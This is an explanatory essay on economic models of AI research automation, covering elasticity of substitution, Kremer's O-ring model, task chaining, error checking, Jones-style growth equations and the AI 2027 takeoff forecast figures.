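# Weakest-link and average-skill models of when AI research becomes automated

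## What does it mean to automate AI research, and why does it matter how tasks combine?

Research automation means AI systems doing the tasks that produce better AI systems, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It uses Good's phrase for a speed-up that would fit years of AI advances into months or less.

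*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes degrees of automation ranging from AI that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers running the whole process. Being able to automate research also differs from having done it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), regulation or slow adoption might lead companies to keep employing human researchers even after AI could match them at equal cost. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, stopped using "recursive self-improvement", the popular name for AI improving AI, as a technical term after finding that writers applied it to anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth.

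Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons for people outside the companies to care in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it, and if progress speeds up, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Experts disagree about how much it would speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave only an 18% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon fit into two, even assuming AI systems that outdo human researchers on month-long projects.

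Participants at the workshop often misunderstood each other, which Toner and colleagues traced to different ideas of how automation would go. In one, AI adds perhaps 20% to researchers' productivity at first, then multiplies it by 10, 100 and 1,000 as it takes over more of the work, and no bottleneck lasts long. In another, AI takes over coding and running experiments but never learns to come up with whole new research programmes, so overall progress stays at a pace people can manage. People who agree on what AI can do today could still hold either view. Much of the disagreement is about whether plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

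### The tasks that go into a new model

Nobody has a widely accepted inventory of AI research. The breakdowns by Toner and colleagues and by Chan, Padarath and colleagues overlap a good deal, though, and between them they suggest a workable list:

1. Choosing problems: proposing hypotheses, ranking them, and setting a direction for months of work.
2. Designing experiments: deciding what to compare with what, on which data, and by which test.
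3. Writing code: implementing the experiment, fixing bugs, making the program run efficiently.
4. Running experiments: spreading the job over many machines, watching for crashes and, in large training runs, stepping in by rule of thumb when something looks wrong.
5. Interpreting results, above all the unexpected ones.
6. Reviewing: checking that the code does what its author meant and that the experiment supports the finding, before anyone builds on either.
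7. Deciding what to scale up: dividing scarce computing power among competing ideas, and picking the few that go into the next big model.

Raising money, hiring staff and buying chips matter too, but they fall outside the core work.

AI does not handle all seven equally well. Toner and colleagues rank research work roughly by how hard it looks to automate, starting with engineering as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the last two. This is a problem because people who expect a bottleneck mostly expect to find it there. Automation may also change the list of tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that human work could shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, in which case people would do more reviewing and less coding.

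### Share of tasks, speed of people, speed of progress

Discussions of research automation often run together three quantities that can differ by large factors.

The automated share, written α, is the fraction of research work, weighted by the human time it needs, that AI can do. Coding is only one of the seven tasks, so the share of code that AI writes is not α. A common measure of what an AI system can do is its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks behind METR's time-horizon figures come from software engineering, machine-learning engineering and small computer-use jobs. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence about the third and fourth items on the list and much weaker evidence about the first.

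Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. It has several meanings because people change their mix of work when AI speeds up part of it. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and changes to a program, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a program change to an hour but doesn't speed up the documents. The uplift is 67% on the engineer's old mix of work and 200% on the new mix, which contains far more program changes. The value of the output rises by 124% if both kinds of work matter equally and neither is any use alone. The engineer could truthfully report any of these three numbers, so METR's survey of AI users, published in May 2026, asks about gains in value and gains in speed separately.

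Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a personal example of how time saved can overstate the real gain. If a chatbot does in five minutes a literature review that would otherwise take eight hours, the time saved is equivalent to doubling that day's working hours. The real gain is much smaller because Cunningham would mostly not have spent a day on the review without the chatbot.

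Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI does much of the research. Speeding up researchers does not speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed-up in progress equals the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, if compute is fixed, researchers must work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research essay on one of the AI company Anthropic's models, gives a guess nearer five times.

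Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how much these quantities can differ. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI writes over 80% of the code the company adopts, engineers add eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the median researcher reports about four times the output. But a company document that Kwa quotes puts the gain in overall progress "well short of" a doubling.

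### Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

Economists calculate the speed of research from the speed of its tasks using a production function, a formula that takes the quantity of each input and returns the quantity of output. Here the inputs are research tasks and the output is research progress.

The two camps differ on one number in that formula, the elasticity of substitution, σ. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. Here, if coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, a sensible team raises its ratio of coding to other work by σ percent. Kwa's examples are left and right shoes, where σ is zero because more of one is useless without the other, and butter and margarine, where σ is high. Inputs are called complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

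The usual formula is the constant-elasticity one, so called because σ stays the same whatever the mix:

Y = [ w₁·x₁^ρ + w₂·x₂^ρ + … + wₙ·xₙ^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output as a multiple of its level before AI. The variables x₁ to xₙ are the amounts done of each of the n tasks, also as multiples of their levels before AI. The weights w₁ to wₙ are each task's share of working time before AI, and they add up to one. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten for use in the formula.

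As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the smallest of the x's, so the task that lags furthest behind sets the output. This is the pure weakest-link case. The O-ring model, a related multiplicative model, deals with tasks done badly rather than slowly. As σ grows without limit, the formula becomes the weighted average of the x's, which is the average-skill case. At σ = 1, it is a weighted product, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

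Substitution can happen within a task or between tasks. AI can replace a human within a task, as when a coding agent writes a program that an engineer would have written. Strength in one task can also make up for weakness in another, as when a laboratory with poor judgement about what to try tries everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that human and AI work add together within any task AI can do, so either can fully replace the other, but that σ is below one between tasks. Showing that AI can perfectly replace programmers would therefore not settle the dispute between weakest-link and average-skill models, which is about σ between tasks.

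### A project with ten tasks

Suppose a laboratory has ten people, and each project consists of ten equally large tasks. Each person does one task, and the team finishes one project a week. Now AI makes nine of the tasks 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the tenth.

Suppose first that no one switches tasks. Nine people finish their part in under half an hour, then wait until Friday for the tenth. If a project is worthless with a piece missing, the laboratory still completes one project a week, so the speed-up is 1. If the pieces are interchangeable, only the total number matters. Nine people produce 100 pieces each and the tenth produces one, which makes 901 pieces a week instead of 10, a speed-up of about 90.

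Now suppose the nine can help with the slow task. This changes the answer a great deal, even if every project still needs all ten pieces. A project that used to take ten person-weeks now takes one for the slow task and 0.09 for the rest, so ten people complete about 9.2 projects a week.

The general formula for people who can move, which both Kwa and Cunningham use, is

U = [ α·g^(σ−1) + (1 − α) ]^(1/(σ−1))

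where U is the uplift, α is the automated share (here 0.9) and g is how many times faster AI makes that share (here 100). The formula assumes that people divide their time so as to get the most output. The two middle columns below give the speed-up in each case.

| σ between tasks | People stay put | People can move | Time on the slow task after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest link) | 1 | 9.2 | 92% |
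| 0.5 | 9.2 | 28 | 53% |
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 10% |
| Unlimited (average) | 90 | 100 | 0% |

At σ = 0, the formula for people who can move becomes 1/[(1 − α) + α/g]. This is Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a job brings diminishing returns because the rest takes up a growing share of the time. If a tenth of the work is not sped up, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 10, however fast AI gets. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 100, and from σ = 1 upwards there is no limit. Anthropic applies the law to its own organisation, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of the code.

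Amdahl's law and the strictest weakest-link case are both called bottlenecks, but Amdahl's law, usually cited as a reason for pessimism, allows a ninefold speed-up in this example, while the strictest weakest-link case allows none. The table also shows that σ can't be determined from the speed-up alone. A speed-up of 9.2 appears both for strict complements with people who move freely and for σ = 0.5 with people who cannot move. An observer would also need a record of how people spend their hours to distinguish the two cases.

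The value of σ matters little when AI's effects are small. Cunningham calculates that making half of a person's work 1.1 times as fast raises output by 4.8% at σ = 0 and by 5.0% at σ = 2, a difference too small to detect. Making a tenth of the work five times as fast raises output by 8.7% at σ = 0 and by 40% at σ = 2. In the ten-task project, with people free to move between tasks, the work goes 9.2 times as fast at σ = 0 and 90 times as fast at σ = 2. Cunningham also warns that assuming a constant σ is riskier when the time savings are large, so the formula is least reliable where the value of σ matters most.

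How freely people can move between tasks probably deserves more attention than it gets. Kwa, Cunningham and Tadepalli all assume that someone divides the available time in the best possible way. Kwa doubts that this happens in practice, because people may spend extra hours on coding with AI for fun or because company policy encourages it. Differences in skill also limit movement. The figure of 9.2 depends on counting an hour from any of the nine helpers as equal to an hour from the specialist, which is believable if the slow task is reviewing code but much less believable if it is choosing problems. Tadepalli similarly objects that models that measure research effort with a single number imply that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yet Tadepalli's own model treats all human researchers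 as interchangeable.

Some steps take just as long no matter who helps. A large training run can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, and assigning nine more people to watch it will not shorten it. If the slow task is like this, the column where people stay on their original tasks applies.

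## How does the weakest-link model work?

The best-known weakest-link model is about mistakes. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the weather at launch was too cold for one type, the rubber seals called O-rings. Kremer (1993) argues in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* that many ordinary products are vulnerable in the same way. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and bad marketing can ruin a company with an excellent product. Kremer wanted to explain why rich countries produce so much more than poor ones, but the model applies to any work in which one bad step spoils the rest.

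### Output as a product of qualities

Take a product that needs n tasks. Kremer gives each task a quality q between zero and one, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once a worker has done that task. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, which Kremer also includes, expected output is

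Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × (value of flawless work)

Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up quickly when there are many steps. Suppose a research project has 50 steps, each of which either works or ruins the result. If each step works 99% of the time, the project succeeds 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 8% of the time. A worker with 95% reliability has an even chance of finishing a project of 13 or 14 steps, while one with 99% reliability has an even chance at 69 steps. This may be one reason AI time horizons can grow much faster than accuracy on single steps.

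The number of steps depends on how the work is divided. Kremer points out that a waiter's job could count as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three with a quality of about 0.99 each, and that splitting work more finely doesn't create new mistakes. A longer project is riskier only if more things can go wrong in it. The calculation assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent.

The O-ring model multiplies task qualities together, so it resembles the Cobb-Douglas formula, the σ = 1 case in which enough speed in one task can make up for slowness in another. In the O-ring model, however, high quality in one task can't make up for low quality in another, because quality can't exceed one. Perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time raises output by only about 5%, and output, as a share of its full value, can never exceed the quality of the worst task. The model is still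 less strict than the strictest weakest-link case, in which output equals the quality of the worst task. If a project has two tasks with qualities of 0.5 and 0.9, perfecting the better one raises output by 11% in the O-ring model but has no effect in the strictest case.

Kremer also assumes that adding workers to a project cannot make up for their low skill. Two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one within a single project, although a firm can run as many copies of the whole process as it likes.

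These assumptions give the best workers a reason to work together. For example, two projects with two tasks each might share four workers, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.5. Total output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 if each project gets one good worker and one poor one, but 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 if the two good workers share a project. A firm that already has a good worker therefore gains more from hiring another than a firm with a poor worker would, so it outbids that firm. Small differences in skill then turn into large differences in output and pay. By the same reasoning, a more reliable AI model should be worth most to the laboratory whose other steps are already reliable, which would tend to widen the gaps between laboratories.

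Bottlenecks have indirect effects too. Kremer considers an economy in which everyone becomes half as good at two tasks, say maintaining machines and keeping accounts. Output falls by 75%, as does the benefit of getting better at any other task, so people have less reason to learn those other tasks well.

### How a machine changes the remaining work

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add machines to Kremer's model and let quality depend on time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that explains their model, sets it out as follows. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. The firm can rent a machine for any task, which does it at a fixed quality θ for a rent r and takes up none of the worker's time. Since the tasks are alike, the worker does best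 to divide the time equally among those that remain. If machines take over k tasks, output changes as follows:

Before: Y = (a·h/n)ⁿ

After: Y = θᵏ × (a·h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The simplest case has two tasks, one day of work, and quality equal to the fraction of the day spent on a task (n = 2, a = h = 1). Without a machine, the worker spends half a day on each task at a quality of 0.5, so output, the product of the two qualities, is 0.25. If a machine of quality θ takes over one task, the worker spends the whole day on the other and reaches a quality of 1, so output is θ. Ignoring the machine's rent, it is worth using if its quality is above 0.25, even though the worker achieved 0.5 on the same task. A rent of 0.1 would raise the threshold to 0.35. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one of them needs only about 39% of the worker's quality on that task to raise output.

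Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Its strength depends on how much the work improves with extra time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the worker in the two-task job would have reached a quality of 0.71 on each task, and the machine would need a quality above 0.5. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to be better than the human. This matters for AI research because a researcher who spends twice as long choosing a problem may not choose one that is twice as good.

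Taken literally, the formula also gives strange results because it lets quality rise without limit. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and machines are exactly as good as the worker used to be. Automating nine tasks then raises output tenfold, but automating only five raises it 32-fold. Kremer caps quality at one, which can make the gains much smaller. If the worker already does every task at 95% quality, focusing on the five that remain can raise output by at most 29%. The focus mechanism therefore matters most where people currently do a task badly because they lack time.

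Gans and Goldfarb conclude from their model that comparing humans and machines one task at a time is not enough, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. They also conclude that firms may need to adopt machines for several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually, and that workers can earn more when machines take over part of their job.

A job with three tasks shows how bundles arise. Suppose again that quality equals time spent, and that each machine costs 0.1 to rent. Output without machines is 0.037. With machines of quality 0.5, it is 0.125 if the firm rents one and 0.25 if it rents two. After rent, the firm keeps 0.025 with one machine, which is less than it makes without any, and 0.05 with two, which is more. As machines get better, the firm uses none until their quality reaches about 0.49 and then rents two at once. An analyst who considered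 each task separately would predict no automation at that quality.

Suppose pay depends on how much extra working time would add to output. In the two-task job, extra time adds output at a rate of 0.5 per day without the machine and θ per day with it. A machine of quality θ = 0.8 would therefore raise pay by 60%, while one of quality 0.4 would raise output but lower pay. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once automating the whole job is a credible possibility.

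### Why average exposure misleads

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs use exposure indices, which divide a job into tasks, score each by whether AI could help with it, and take a weighted average. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* discusses a well-known 2023 estimate that about 19% of US workers could see AI affect at least half of their tasks. The researchers meant it to show where AI could be involved, but readers often take exposure to mean that a job with a score of 80% will be 80% gone.

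A simple average would work if each task's value were independent of the others. If those values multiply together, two jobs with the same average exposure can have very different prospects. The essay compares management consultants with lorry drivers. AI that analyses data and drafts slides leaves a consultant more time for clients, which may make the consultant more valuable. A lorry driver scores lower on exposure, but the job consists mostly of one task, so a machine that can drive could replace the driver. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026) cites some evidence for this from company data. A 2025 study found that higher average exposure reduces firms' demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in particular tasks can increase it, as people move to the remaining work.

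The automated share α is the same kind of average, weighted by time. We can't tell from an α of 0.9 how well AI does its 90% of the work, or whether people can improve the other 10% by giving it more attention. A laboratory that hands 90% of its work to slightly error-prone AI could produce less than before.

The model also implies that researchers' pay and employment are poor warning signs of full automation. A reader commenting on the essay argues that firms have little reason to automate the last few tasks of a complicated job until machines can do nearly all the others, so workers could become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. High pay for human researchers in the meantime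 would be weak evidence against this forecast.

### Chains of automated steps

The tasks in Gans and Goldfarb's model have no particular order. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at work that people do in sequence, where the product needs every step. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. When AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. An attempt at the chain succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the steps' success rates, and the person keeps trying until it does. The expected human time is

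(time to prompt and check the last step once) ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where m is the number of steps in the chain. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate | Expected time using AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the human should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of time in total. Having AI do all three in a chain takes only 15.6. The chain succeeds 26% of the time, so it needs about four attempts, but each attempt takes only the 4 units needed to check the last step. AI therefore does step 2, even though it fails there 70% of the time and a human would need about half as long. Giving step 2 to a human would mean doing or checking step 1 separately,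 which takes a lot of time.

The order of steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, AI is not worth using, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, AI can do both in one chain, and the total falls to about 24. Better AI may therefore make little difference until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, and then make a large difference.

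Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in real work, using records of what people do with Anthropic's models. They found that AI-executed steps occur in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. This is only indirect evidence about research laboratories, since the data cover business processes and ordinary occupations, and a language model supplied the order of the tasks for the occupations.

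AI research looks well suited to chaining because AI is relatively good at two consecutive steps, writing code and running experiments. Designing experiments comes just before these steps, and interpreting results comes just after. AI could take over design and interpretation as part of a longer chain while still being worse at them than people are, so showing that humans interpret results better would not prove that they will keep doing it.

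But this depends on two assumptions that are doubtful in research. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the last step reveals a failure anywhere in the chain, and that a longer chain takes no longer to check. They note that the second could be relaxed if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. The first is harder to relax. A neat graph at the end of an experiment may look the same whether or not the code behind it has a bug.

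### Which research tasks multiply?

Two tasks are quality complements if doing one badly makes the other worth less. Choosing problems complements other research tasks in this way, because flawless work on a pointless question has little value. So does designing experiments, because good code cannot fix a comparison that mixes up two causes. Interpreting results does too, because misreading a result can waste all the work that produced it.

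Coding is a mixed case. A bug that crashes the program at once usually does little harm beyond the time needed to fix it. A bug that lets test questions slip into the training data can produce an impressive but wrong result, and later projects may build on it. Amdahl's law probably describes running experiments better than the O-ring model does, because the team can often restart a job that crashes and lose mostly time.

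Deciding what to scale up comes last, and mistakes there are especially wasteful. Kremer finds that when work passes through several stages, the most skilled workers should do the later ones, where a mistake destroys more valuable inputs. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, would prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands. At an AI company, a bad decision at the last stage could waste a training run of several months and the research that led to it.

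Qualities multiply within a project but usually not across a whole laboratory, because a laboratory can run many experiments at once and one failure doesn't ruin the others. If a 50-step project succeeds 8% of the time, a laboratory that tries 13 of them gets about one success on average. It benefits only if it can tell which one succeeded, so reviewing is very important.

### Catching errors and trying again

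The main objection to the O-ring model is that people can catch errors and fix them. Unlike a shuttle launch, most research steps can be repeated. Suppose someone catches every failure in the 50-step project and retries each failed step once. A step that works 95% of the time now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the project's chance of success rises from 8% to 88%.

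Imperfect checking helps much less. In the table below, each step works 95% of the time, the check never rejects good work, and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

| Share of errors caught | Reliability of each step | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 8% |
| Half | 97.4% | 26% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 55% |
| All | 99.75% | 88% |

Retries are also less useful if AI tends to repeat its mistakes. If a step that has failed once fails again half the time, the project succeeds only 28% of the time, even with perfect checking. This is a concern when the same model makes both attempts.

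Most of the human time goes to checking. On average only 2.5 of the 50 steps need a retry, but all 50 need a check. If checking a step takes a tenth as long as doing it, the checks take as long as doing five steps by hand. If checking takes as long as doing the work, people save no time by using the AI.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking AI output. More time makes finding an error more likely, with diminishing returns, and the worker stops when further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. A worker who expects no errors doesn't check at all. Suppose that errors take ten minutes to find on average, and that missing one loses 1,000 more minutes than catching it. If AI gets 5% of steps wrong and the worker knows this, the worker should check each step for about 16 minutes, which leaves errors in 1% of steps. If AI gets only 2%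 wrong, the worker should check for about 7 minutes, which still leaves errors in 1% of steps.

With a 1% error rate after checking, the 50-step project succeeds 61% of the time in both cases. The better AI saves nearly eight hours of checking but doesn't make the project more reliable. Reliability would improve only if AI got fewer than 1% of steps wrong, or if missed errors became more harmful or easier to find. If a worker trusts the AI too much, believing its error rate is 1% when it is 5%, they don't check anything, and the project's chance of success falls from 61% to 8%.

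Such a change can happen suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical paper, shows that a small difference in how efficiently people work by hand can move them from doing a task entirely by themselves to handing it to AI without checking the result. Whether AI raises or lowers the quality of their work depends heavily on how good they are at checking.

People can also get better work by asking for several versions and keeping the best. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) models social science research done this way with language models. The expected quality of the best version grows as the number of versions raised to the power 1/χ, where χ is higher if the versions are more alike in quality. Doubling the expected quality takes four versions at χ = 2 and 32 at χ = 5. More versions also create more coordination work. Human oversight multiplies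 overall quality in this model, so poor oversight can cancel the benefit of many versions.

Laboratories could avoid much of the checking if AI became reliable enough, but making it that reliable may be expensive. For computer vision, Li and colleagues estimate that moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, and they conclude that partial automation is often cheapest. They also find that automation goes further when many users share the cost of one system. AI companies can spread costs this way because they can use the same models for their own research and for paying customers, so the argument for permanent partial automation is probably weaker for them than for most firms.

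The O-ring model therefore implies tighter limits on automation for some research tasks than for others. Coding errors are often easy to catch with automatic tests, although Anthropic's trouble with human code review shows that checking can still become a bottleneck. Choosing problems is much harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and by then a bad choice has already done most of its harm. Decisions about what to scale up are also hard to check, because the only conclusive test may be the large training run itself.

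## How does the average-skill model work?

In its simplest form, an average-skill model adds up what every researcher contributes, human or AI, without dividing research into tasks. The total determines the speed of progress.

### A law of motion for ideas

Most forecasts of this kind borrow an equation from growth economics. Earlier models had implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the history of industrialised countries didn't fit, since growth had not risen in step with research effort. Jones's version lets ideas get harder to find. In the notation that Tadepalli uses for AI research, it is

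Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here how good AI software is, and Ȧ is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, and the constant δ sets the scale.

The exponent λ lies between zero and one and accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% at λ = 0.5, because researchers working in parallel often try the same things.

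The number β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same research effort keeps adding the same amount to A, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If λ = 0.5 as well, a laboratory must quadruple its research effort every time A doubles to keep A's percentage growth steady. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

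Steady growth therefore needs steadily growing effort. Jones later compares research to car making, where more workers make more cars, and concludes that growth in income per person ultimately depends on growth in population. AI could change this, because better software supplies more researchers, so A raises R. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own only if it adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

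### Counting AI workers as people

Economists measure R in efficiency units, so a researcher who achieves twice as much as a colleague counts as two. Forecasters can then add AI with very little trouble:

R = L + q·N

L is the number of human researchers, N is the number of AI workers running at once, and q is how much each AI worker achieves compared with a human. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 4,000 AI workers, each half as productive as a person. The AI workers triple research effort, which makes progress three times as fast at λ = 1 and 1.7 times as fast at λ = 0.5. If better software lets the same chips run 8,000 workers, research effort rises to five times its original level.

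Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, do this for the fictional company in AI 2027, a scenario they published with several colleagues in April 2025. The company has computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses 5% of it to run AI researchers. That is enough for 200,000 copies, which Kokotajlo and Lifland treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans, or 1.5 million top researchers in efficiency units.

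*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also counts "digital workers", but it is only partly an average-skill model because it separately tracks the share of tasks they can do.

### Adding up savings by cost share

Another way of averaging keeps the tasks but weights each one by its share of total cost. It rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which can be applied without knowing σ. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity of an efficient economy raises overall productivity by the size of the gain times that activity's share of spending.

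Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to the whole US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of output and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7%. A forecaster could apply the same method to a laboratory by listing its tasks, their shares of the budget and the savings on each.

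However, the theorem holds only for small changes. In the ten-task project, where AI makes nine tasks 100 times faster, the theorem can be read in at least three ways. Multiplying the 99% saving by the nine-tenths of the cost it applies to, as Acemoglu does, gives a gain of 89%, or a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the 89% is instead a fall in total cost, the same budget buys 9.2 times as much, as Amdahl's law gives. Using the cost share as an exponent gives a speed-up of 100^0.9, or about 63 times. Kwa does something like this in one version of a model of research at Anthropic, where the exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spend on coding.

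The three readings nearly agree for small gains, so cost shares are a good guide to those but not to the large gains that people disagree about.

### Waiting for one measure to pass the human level

Some forecasts choose a single measure of AI's general ability, extend its trend, and date automation to when it passes the human level. Early ones compared computers with the brain. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Recent forecasts often use METR's time horizon instead. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended the time-horizon trend as one way to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

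The human level is hard to place on such a scale. Kokotajlo wonders whether automating coding would require a time horizon of one month or 100 years, at 80% reliability. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings. Since the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months, requiring the longer one would delay the projected date of automation by three and a half to six years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

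A single measure also doesn't show which skills it leaves out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats software engineering and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) as one ability. METR says the model can therefore predict when automation arrives but not how fast progress would be afterwards, which could depend on how far AI's research taste exceeds humans'.

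### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland supported this timeline with two estimates for each step. The first is how long human researchers would need to complete the step without AI help or extra chips. The second is how many times faster AI makes software progress at the start and end of the step.

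| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every mental task | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These figures are medians, and the uncertainty is huge. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human work. The estimate for the first step includes a 15% chance that no further work is needed.

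By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers. They calculated the 25-fold speed-up partly as follows. Making everyone 30 times as fast speeds up progress only sevenfold, because each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many workers triples that speed-up, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. They then cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gives 26.

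The first two steps turn a 900-fold increase in labour into a 21-fold increase in speed, which is about what the law of motion gives with λ = 0.45. The forecast therefore already includes steep diminishing returns to extra workers. It also includes a bottleneck at the coding stage, where coding becomes about 100 times as fast but overall progress becomes only five times as fast.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The factor of 2.5 comes from asking eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25. The sevenfold figure rests on informal polls about computing power, one of which had six respondents. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied together every separate benefit they could think of and got a speed-up of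 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The same problem appeared in a survey by other researchers, in which five people from leading AI companies estimated that a huge AI workforce would speed up progress about fivefold, but their estimates for the separate benefits multiplied to 14.

### How the authors changed their model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced its timelines and takeoff models. With median settings, the old timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder exists, and about one year came from including experiment compute.

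Part of the change corrected a mistake. The old timelines model assumed that AI which doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, as if β in the law of motion were zero. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives the example of an AI that speeds up research a million times but would achieve very little because it arrives when software is almost as efficient as it can be. The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because its speed-ups compare humans and AI working on the same problem from the same starting point.

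The new model also splits research into two skills. Coding covers everything to do with carrying out experiments. Research taste covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Research effort is then

R = research taste × experiment throughput

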